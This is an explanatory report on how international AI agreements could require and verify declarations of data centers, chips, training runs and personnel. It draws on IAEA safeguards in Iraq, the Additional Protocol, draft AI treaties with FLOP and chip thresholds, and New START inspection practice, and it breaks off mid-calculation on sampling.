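# Verifying Declared and Undeclared AI Facilities, Research and Personnel under International Agreements

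## What declarations do in arms agreements, and what they cannot show alone

In an arms agreement, a declaration is a party's formal statement of the sites, equipment, activities or people that the agreement covers. The main nuclear and chemical agreements rely on declarations, which a verifier (another state or an international body) checks through inspections, measurements and its own intelligence. Researchers have proposed the same method for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The inspected state or company would list its large data centers, the work they do and perhaps the people who do it, and the verifier would compare the list with what it can observe. But a verifier can check every entry on a list and still learn little about what the party left off it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material worldwide, encountered this problem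 in Iraq in 1991.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear program

Iraq had belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) since 1969. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material under agreements that follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. In practice, each state reported how much uranium and plutonium it held and where, and inspectors checked these reports against their own counts and measurements. They also used seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. The aim was to notice in good time if a state diverted declared material to a weapon.

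Thorne, who served on the IAEA's Action Team in Iraq, recounted in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the agency's inspections there had consisted of two visits a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. The inspectors saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information about it.

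After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons and authorized the IAEA to inspect known and suspected sites. On 18 April 1991, in its first declaration, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. Nine days later, in a second declaration, it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about. When the first inspection team arrived in May, half of it looked for the reactor fuel that had been under safeguards before the war and soon found most of it. Iraqi staff had moved some highly enriched uranium to pits in farmland at the height of the bombing, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was. The other half of the team looked for undeclared work and found stripped buildings and burned records. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer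 factory, the team noticed rows of identical distribution cabinets and an electrical supply far too large for such a factory.

Intelligence from governments then helped reveal what the site visits had missed. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left, and American veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation, a way of enriching uranium (raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). The second team followed the equipment from one military camp to another and finally photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying it away. On 7 July Iraq handed over a third declaration, which listed three enrichment methods but maintained that Iraq had always complied with the NPT. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes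 of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. According to a history of the program by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq admitted in mid-October to weaponization research at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had been visiting twice a year.

The auditors had checked the material that Iraq declared, and most of it was still there to count, so it would be unfair to call them simply careless. The undeclared program came to light because Iraq had lost a war and inspectors had powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement gives them. In *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a training text from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one speaker calls these "dream conditions for verification", which a verifier of an AI agreement could not count on.

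Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's governing bodies concluded that INFCIRC/153 already gave the agency the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. The agency had lacked the information and access to do so. South Africa and North Korea raised related questions in the same decade, and PNNL's text traces the Additional Protocol to all three cases. The protocol's model text (INFCIRC/540) dates from 1997. A state that adopts the protocol declares much more than its nuclear material and gives inspectors wider access.

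### Correctness and completeness

The terms "correct" and "complete" come from this history and recur throughout the field. A declaration is correct if everything stated in it is true, and complete if the party has left out nothing that it should have declared. Iraq's declarations were incorrect because they placed its work on centrifuges, another enrichment method, at Tuwaitha. An IAEA report of 1995 confirmed that the work had gone on at Rashdiya, in the northern suburbs of Baghdad. The declarations were also incomplete because they omitted the 400 tonnes of uranium.

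An inspector can test whether a declaration is correct by picking an entry and going to look. Omitted items have no entry to pick, so testing whether the declaration is complete means reasoning from traces elsewhere, such as an oversized power line, an import that matches no known use, or a photograph of a truck.

The IAEA's yearly findings follow the same division. In its conclusions for 2006, reproduced by the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute, the agency covered 78 states that had full safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It concluded only that their declared material had remained in peaceful use. Iran received the same finding, while questions about the completeness of its declarations remained open. Where a state applies the protocol faithfully, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material and activities.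 At the end of 2020, 72 countries had that status, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Even the broader conclusion rests on the agency having found no indication of undeclared work, which is weaker than proof that none exists.

An AI agreement could apply the distinction to facilities, processes and personnel. If a party declares one data center with 20,000 chips, the declaration is incorrect if the building holds 30,000, and incomplete if the party runs a second large data center that it did not list. A process can be a training run or a line of research. A developer might report one large training run accurately but omit another, or omit a series of experiments on a technique that the agreement forbids. An agreement might also require a roster of the staff who design the largest models, which would be incomplete if it left out a team doing that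 work.

A declared facility can house undeclared work. For example, declared engineers may carry out an undeclared training run on declared chips in a declared data center. Iraq did something similar at Tuwaitha, where it declared the site but not the weapons research inside it.

### Why a declaration helps even when a cheater signs it

A government that intends to cheat can sign a declaration as easily as an honest one can, but the declaration still changes what the verifier has to prove. Suppose inspectors find a hall with 5,000 AI chips in it. Without a declaration, they would have to show what the chips were for, and the owner could claim weather forecasting, drug design or film effects, all of which are plausible and hard to disprove afterwards. If the agreement obliges each party to declare every site with more than 1,000 chips, omitting the hall is itself a breach, whatever the chips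 were used for. The verifier then has to show only that the hall holds more than 1,000 chips and is missing from the declaration.

Natural uranium has peaceful uses, so states could have argued for years over what Iraq meant to do with its stock. But Iraq had a duty to report the uranium, and failing to do so was a violation whatever the purpose. When IAEA members discussed the inspections in 1991, the British delegate called Iraq's program a "clear breach" of both the NPT and the safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting, and said that Iraq had made matters worse by trying to conceal it. He was referring to the whole weapons program, which is a far graver matter than the failure to report uranium.

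The same reasoning applies to access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a party with something to hide may refuse to cooperate, so that the verifier never sees the violation. An agreement can define the refusal as a procedural violation, and the other parties can presume that the refusing party is hiding a substantive one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

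This works only if somebody finds the undeclared hall and the agreement defines what it covers precisely enough that nobody can argue a found item is out of scope. An honest party that forgets a site also commits a breach, so the response has to allow for mistakes.

### Chips, data centers, training runs and FLOP

AI chips are processors that carry out very many simple calculations in parallel, which is what modern AI models need. Analysts commonly convert the computing power of different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. It matters to verifiers that these chips are physical objects that can be counted.

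A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses such chips in racks and supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The biggest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much power as a city. Companies use them to create models and to run finished ones for customers.

A training run creates a model. A developer feeds large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch, using thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. The resulting file fits on a few disks. Verifiers therefore have something large to look for during a run, but may not afterwards.

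FLOP stands for one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind these chips perform, and it is the unit in which developers count the computation of a training run. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ of them per second at the precision common in training. If 5,000 such chips work for 90 days at 40 percent of that peak, the total comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

5,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

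A verifier who knows what chips a site had and for how long can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate the most training the site could have done.

### Four subgoals, and the one without a starting point

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to divide verification into four subgoals. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only large-scale use of computing power, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. They use "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps models, data and code confidential.

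| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | Where the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Models and their outputs came about in the way the party claims | A declared training run or other use |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | A declared model and its test results |
| 2A | Known data centers did no work beyond what the party reported | A known building with known chips |
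| 2B | Nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations | Nothing that the party has declared |

Subgoal 1A is to check that a declaration is accurate. If a developer reports that it trained a model on certain data with a certain program, the verifier wants evidence that this run, and no other, produced the model. Once the model's origin is established, subgoal 1B is to check that the model obeys the rule, for instance by staying within a limit on dangerous capabilities in an agreed test. Baker and colleagues add that someone still has to work out whether such a rule achieves its purpose, since a party could show that it kept a training run under a FLOP limit even if that limit was set at the wrong level.

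With 2A the verifier begins to look for undeclared activity, but the chips' physical capacity limits how much there can be. A data center with 10,000 chips has a capacity of 300,000 chip-days in a thirty-day month. Declared training, declared service to customers and idle time must add up to that figure, and any shortfall needs an explanation.

No comparable total exists for 2B, unless the verifier can keep count of chips from the factory onward. The claim to be verified is that something is absent from an entire country or from the territory of friendly countries. Finding one hidden data center would disprove that claim, but searches that find nothing can only reduce the number of places where a large site could be. A verifier may therefore reach near certainty on the first three subgoals but will have to settle for a probability on the fourth.

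Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about 2B than this might suggest. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips themselves, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. The last three layers bear on every subgoal, including hidden sites, and could start soonest. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of these three as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices for the technical layers, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research makes substantial progress.

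### Where diplomacy stands

A search of the news up to early December 2026 found no international agreement that requires its parties to declare AI facilities, chips or training runs.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued after Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, announces an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The White House text, which ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) quote in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Both sides promised a further exchange in or by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary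 Scott Bessent said that month that the United States expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

An incident channel carries notices of things that have gone wrong and requires no inventory of what each side owns. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Such rules would at least create a habit of reporting to build on.

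According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). With one of the two leading AI powers opposed to global regulation, a treaty with mandatory declarations looks distant, although incidents have changed governments' minds before.

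Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary US accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models through internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord cannot be enforced in court, though its text leaves room for later laws. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced deadlines of the end of the year for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards.

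The auditors could eventually give outsiders some practice in examining AI developers. But each company hires its own auditors, none of the published terms require companies to list their data centers or chips, and no foreign government receives anything. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, so two of the world's largest data-center operators and a major chip designer are outside the arrangement.

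## Deciding what must be declared: sites, chips, training runs and people

An agreement that limits large training runs could require each party to declare only those runs. The nuclear and chemical agreements require parties to declare much more, including research, buildings, equipment and trade, even though these may break no rule. They do so because a party that hides a forbidden activity can seldom hide everything the activity depends on.

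### Declaring what surrounds the forbidden activity

Article 2 of the Additional Protocol lists what a state must report beyond its accounts of nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain each duty and include sample forms completed for an imaginary state called Ruritania.

The first duty is to declare research that uses no nuclear material. Engineers can bring a uranium centrifuge to an advanced stage without putting uranium in it, so inspectors who only count material would miss the work. The state must therefore describe and locate each relevant project that it funds, authorizes or controls, at home or abroad. It need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about private research on the most sensitive steps, such as enrichment.

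The state also describes every building on a nuclear site, including its size, use and contents, and attaches a map. Ruritania lists a cafeteria and a visitor center alongside the fuel laboratory. The IAEA wants this much detail because undeclared work could use the staff and services of a declared site, as Iraq's did at Tuwaitha. Third, the state declares factories that carry out any of 15 activities, including making centrifuge parts and reactor control rods. Finally, the state reports its exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm that a shipment arrived.

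These entries refer to one another. Ruritania's site list describes building RA-18 as a center that develops enrichment technology and makes centrifuges, and its research declaration lists the building as the address of a laser enrichment study. In the first yearly update, the agency behind the study leases half the building, up from a third, but the entry for the study has not changed. An analyst who reads the two forms together has a reason to ask what the extra space is for, although the explanation may be innocent. To leave the building out, Ruritania would have to adjust several declarations and hope that no foreign supplier had reported a delivery there.

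Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to declare where its chemical weapons are, how much it has of each, and which plants made them, and to provide a general plan for destroying them. Each state must also declare laboratories and test sites built or used mainly to develop such weapons. It must declare any weapons it has sent to or received from others, so a supplier's declaration can reveal a recipient that has not declared its weapons.

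### What a draft AI treaty would require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the full text of an AI treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress toward such systems, and a new Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

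Parties would declare chips by "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they share a location, have fast links between them or work together on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the limit, and a third in the same building makes the set a covered cluster. Each party would gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. Broken chips would stay on the register until somebody certifies their destruction.

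The register is narrower than its nuclear counterpart. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, but parties would not have to list either. A verifier could compare both with the number of chips declared, so leaving them out removes an easy check.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need a report before they start. The developer's government would give the verifier an estimate of the total computation and supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The cap is 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. Any additional training of a model that predates the agreement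 counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed in mid-2025, and many of these are public files that nobody can withdraw.

The draft restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training AI outside monitored facilities, and advances in making or designing AI chips. The verifier would sort this work into prohibited research and controlled research, which each government would monitor and open to review. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

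### Why people and research are harder to define than chips

A chip has a model number and a published speed, so two inspectors who count the same rack should reach the same total, but whether a project is restricted research depends on what it is for and what it might lead to. This problem also arose in the nuclear agreements, which cover a much narrower subject. The Additional Protocol names seven stages of the nuclear fuel cycle and exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research". The first guidelines, in 1997, mostly repeated those words, and by 2004 the IAEA had concluded that states needed more help.

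The IAEA now suggests asking whether the research, if it succeeded, would have a direct application, and whether that application relates directly to one of the seven stages. Measuring how fast certain chemicals react, as a step toward a process for reprocessing spent fuel, meets both criteria and should be declared. Similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope doesn't meet the second. The IAEA accepts that some cases will still need judgment and invites states to ask about them.

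AI research would produce many more doubtful cases. Suppose a team finds a faster way to train models that predict the shapes of proteins. The team's purpose is medical, but the method might also speed up training for general-purpose models. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly increase" general capabilities, and the team and a verifier might not know whether this one would until someone tries it.

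Deciding which people to cover is also hard. A roster could hold a few hundred names or several million, depending on how an agreement defines who must be declared. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip and hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The people on a roster also have a claim to privacy, and a foreign government could use the list to recruit or intimidate them.

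The draft does not require parties to provide such a roster, although some of its proposed checks, such as tracking where former AI researchers work, would need one. The Additional Protocol offers a milder model, in which a research entry gives the organization, address, project and aims but need not name the scientists. An AI agreement could begin the same way and call for names only where a project raises questions.

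### Setting the chip threshold and the training threshold together

A compute threshold can apply to a training run, counted in FLOP, or to a cluster, counted in chips or in FLOP per second. The two are linked, because a cluster that is too small to declare can still complete a large run if its owner is patient. An H100 performs at most 989 teraFLOP (989 × 10¹² FLOP) per second in FP16, a common number format for training. At 40 percent utilization, meaning 40 percent of that peak, 16 of them deliver:

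16 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² FLOP ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 158 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and FP8, a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. On either set of figures, the owner of 16 undeclared chips could pass the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

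The chip threshold is less well matched to the limit on post-training. The same 16 chips would reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate and in about 73 days at the faster one. Someone could therefore exceed the limit while modifying an existing powerful model, using hardware they never had to declare. Preventing this would require a lower chip threshold or some other check on small clusters.

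Negotiators can also use this arithmetic to derive the chip threshold from the training ban. To be sure that no undeclared cluster can do 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, they have to set the threshold at about 80 H100s or lower. For a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure is about 800. A treaty with a high training limit and a very low chip threshold would burden many owners without preventing much, while one with a low training limit and a high chip threshold would let undeclared clusters exceed the limit. The calculation also assumes that each cluster works separately. A single cluster of 16 chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but ten such clusters working together would need only six months, so the draft counts chips that share a task as one cluster.

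Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compiles those of Scher and colleagues and of three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The table below lists their figures, with speeds also converted into H100s at the FP16 rate.

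| Proposal | Run needs a license or monitoring above | Run banned above | Cluster needs a license or monitoring above | Cluster banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) |
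| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) |

At 40 percent utilization, the largest cluster exempt from licensing under the proposal by Miotti and colleagues would take about eight years to complete a training run that requires a license. Under Aguirre's proposal, the largest exempt cluster would take between nine and ten months, so a patient operator could complete such a run. This is the drawback of Aguirre's chip threshold, which would exempt many more owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues give a limit for training runs but none for clusters, so their figures alone do not determine which chip owners would have to make declarations.

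A lower threshold covers more of the computing power that could be used to violate an agreement, but it also requires more owners to declare their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. These counts include data centers of all kinds, many with few or no AI chips. Even so, lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 could multiply the number of sites to consider by at least seven. Staff would have to read each declared site's forms and visit it, and more of the owners would be universities, hospitals and ordinary companies with confidential data and no part in advanced AI.

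Even the 16-chip rule would not affect most hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. But Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Their treaty text gives parties 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, while the timetable in their appendix doesn't cover clusters that small until the second year. The appendix's timetable looks more realistic, and it still requires the largest sites to be registered on the first day. The threshold may have to be lowered later if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

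Small owners do not need to fill in the same forms as large ones. The IAEA has simplified guidelines for states with very little nuclear material, and an AI agreement could likewise require a full file on a large data center and a one-page entry for a small cluster.

### The baseline date, the updates and the past

A baseline declaration describes what a party has on a particular day. Under the Additional Protocol, the first declaration is due within 180 days after the protocol takes effect, and the state normally chooses which day in that period to describe. This works for reactors because they stay where they are, but chips can cross a border in a day. If two parties chose different dates, a shipment between them could appear in both declarations or in neither. An AI agreement would work better if all parties used the same date.

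Nuclear updates are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. Export reports are instead due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. A state with no exports still has to file a form that reads "Nothing to declare", so a state hiding an export has to make a false statement rather than just leave the export out. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have 30 days to make their first declaration. Article III also gives them 30 days to report any later change in the riot control agents they hold, such as tear gas. The United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty.

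The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require parties to update the chip register at least every 90 days. Running at 40 percent utilization, 5,000 H100s would exceed the draft's threshold for banned training in about six days, so quarterly updates alone would not catch a violation in time. The draft therefore also requires reports before each large run, and 14 days' notice and the verifier's approval before anyone moves AI chips.

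Drafters must also decide how far back a declaration should go. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare production plants and weapons transfers going back to 1 January 1946. It lets a state leave out weapons buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985, since a complete record of those was probably impossible to compile. The Additional Protocol requires less historical information, although the IAEA finds it helpful to know what a building was once used for, particularly if that use involved nuclear material.

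The draft AI treaty has no comparable duty. It caps further training of old models but does not ask parties to list the models they have already trained, and it relies on sellers' records from the previous few years to show who bought chips. This is a weakness because a model trained in secret the month before the treaty took effect would be at least as useful to its owner as one trained the month after, but the owner would not have to declare it. If parties had to declare past training runs above the threshold, with the site and dates of each, inspectors could compare those declarations with electricity bills and purchase records from the same months. Old records are often incomplete, so this duty should probably go back only a few years.

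### What happens when a party corrects its declaration late

Any first inventory of thousands of chips will contain mistakes, and officials are more likely to report them if it is safe to do so. The IAEA accepts corrections and additions at any time. It assumes that any earlier entry not mentioned in an update still holds, so an error stands until someone corrects it.

Scher and colleagues are stricter. Under their draft treaty, a government that discovers a training run above the limits must report and stop it, and the run may resume only if the verifier agrees. The draft doesn't promise leniency for coming forward. Scher and colleagues also presume that any unauthorized development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, the most serious breach of the treaty. A government that reported such a run at one of its own companies would therefore give its main rival evidence of that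 breach, and some officials would prefer to end the run without reporting it.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy unregistered chips from private owners, or let the owners keep them in a monitored facility with cheap electricity as a reward. Governments could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

An amnesty for states could follow the same reasoning. For a fixed period after the baseline date, say six months, a party could add forgotten sites or chips without being found in breach. After that, a correction would count as voluntary only if the party made it before the verifier asked about the item. Iraq's declaration of 7 July 1991 would have failed this test, because it came after inspectors had photographed the trucks carrying the equipment away.

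Under an amnesty for late declarations, a cheater could keep a site off the list for as long as that seemed safe and declare it when discovery looked likely. Two conditions would make this less attractive. First, the party would have to supply the history of whatever it added, including when it acquired the chips and how it had used them since, and inspectors would check that history. Second, the amnesty would cover the failure to declare the site but not any prohibited training run there.

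### Reporting duties that already exist

Some developers already have to report to a government. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

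New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News. The law is aimed at companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier would learn from a register of companies whom to ask about large runs, but not where the chips are.

The notices under these two laws give a public authority dated records that a verifier could later compare with a party's declaration, if the authority agreed to share them. But neither law was written to check a treaty, and neither requires an inventory of data centers or chips. The EU also exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, which are among those a foreign government would most want to know about.

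If a provider fails to notify the European Commission of a model, the Commission can still bring the model under the rules by designating it on its own initiative. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file required reports or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small for the largest AI companies, which have billions of dollars in revenue. Under the draft treaty, each government would have to set penalties that deter its own developers from restricted research. The other parties could respond to an unauthorized training run above the limits with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force.

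## Checking that declared facilities match their declarations

After a party submits its register of sites and chips, the verifier must check whether the entries are true. The United States and Russia did this for missiles and bombers under New START, which limited their long-range nuclear forces from February 2011 to February 2026. Both sides kept a shared database, and each sent inspectors to compare a small sample of the other's entries with the actual weapons.

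### How New START checked a list of missiles

New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. Every six months the two governments exchanged new figures, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which for a missile was usually its factory serial number. The treaty database also gave the location of missiles that were not deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, if one of these missiles turned up anywhere else, its owner was in violation. The other side could therefore prove a breach by finding one missile in the wrong place, without counting the whole force.

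Notices of movement kept the database current between exchanges. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to warn the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and to report its arrival. American satellites could then follow the journey. The two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notices by the time of the 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

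Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. A fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) lists ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places with only non-deployed ones. Both countries used all 18 in 2011. At a missile base, the hosts first handed over a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked its number. The order mattered because the hosts had to commit to a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

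This routine broke down long before the treaty expired. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. It argued that Western sanctions on flights, visas and payments kept its own inspectors out of the United States, according to *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notices. The United States then withheld its own.

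The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Ten months later there were still no negotiations on a successor. When the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised only a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

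The years without inspections showed how much the United States could learn from its national technical means (satellites and other remote sensors) and other intelligence. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number, though the department could not determine whether it did. The department added that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. A verifier of AI data centers would probably face a similar problem. From outside, it could notice that a site had doubled in size, but it might well miss a 10 percent increase in the number of chips in the same halls.

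### Applying the procedure to a data center

The IAEA begins checking a nuclear plant before any nuclear material arrives, through a process it calls design information verification. A state with safeguards under INFCIRC/153 must give the agency the plant's design, and inspectors compare it with the building during and after construction.

Inspectors would look at a data center's electrical supply, its cooling plant, the number of rack positions and the routes of the cables leaving the building. These are easiest to see during construction, while the walls and floors are still open. A site for 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts. If the drawings show a supply of 30 megawatts, the owner may be planning to expand or may have more chips on order than it has declared, and the verifier should ask which before the equipment is installed. The cable routes matter because later checks on data traffic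 work only if the inspectors know every line out of the building. At existing data centers, inspectors would have to rely on old drawings and their own surveys, which give less assurance.

Next, the inspectors count the chips and match them to the register. A standard server holds eight H100s under a cover, so inspectors at a site with 10,000 chips would have to open 1,250 servers. The 1991 START treaty, a predecessor of New START, used a counting rule that could avoid this work. Its parties counted launchers instead of warheads and credited each launcher with a fixed number of warheads for its type of missile, in most cases the largest number the missile had carried in tests. An AI agreement could likewise credit every standard server with eight chips. This would overstate the holdings of an owner with half-empty servers, but that owner could invite the inspectors to open them and correct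 the figure.

A serial number on a label is weak evidence, since anyone can print a label. Inspectors would also want to read the number electronically from the chip. If the same number appears at two sites, they should treat it as a discrepancy.

After the count, the inspectors could seal the server cabinets and put cameras at the doors. On later visits they could check the seals and the footage instead of counting everything again. But AI hardware breaks often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's figures for the training of its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip operation, or about five a day at a site with 10,000 chips. Technicians may have to open a cabinet for each failure, so broken seals would be routine. The owner would have to log every opening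 and every replacement part, and the inspectors would compare the log with the footage. Tamper-proof server enclosures would help, but Baker and colleagues list them among the equipment that engineers still have to design.

The inspectors would then return at random times and at short notice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice before chips are moved, so inspectors who arrive within a day or two of announcing a visit should find every chip at its registered location, except those with a movement notice or a repair record.

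### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share f of the entries in a register is false, because the chip is missing or is not of the declared type. One random check hits a true entry, and so finds nothing wrong, with probability 1 − f. If the inspectors make n independent checks, the probability that all of them find nothing wrong is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

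1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1 percent and the inspectors want a probability of 95 percent, they need the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05:

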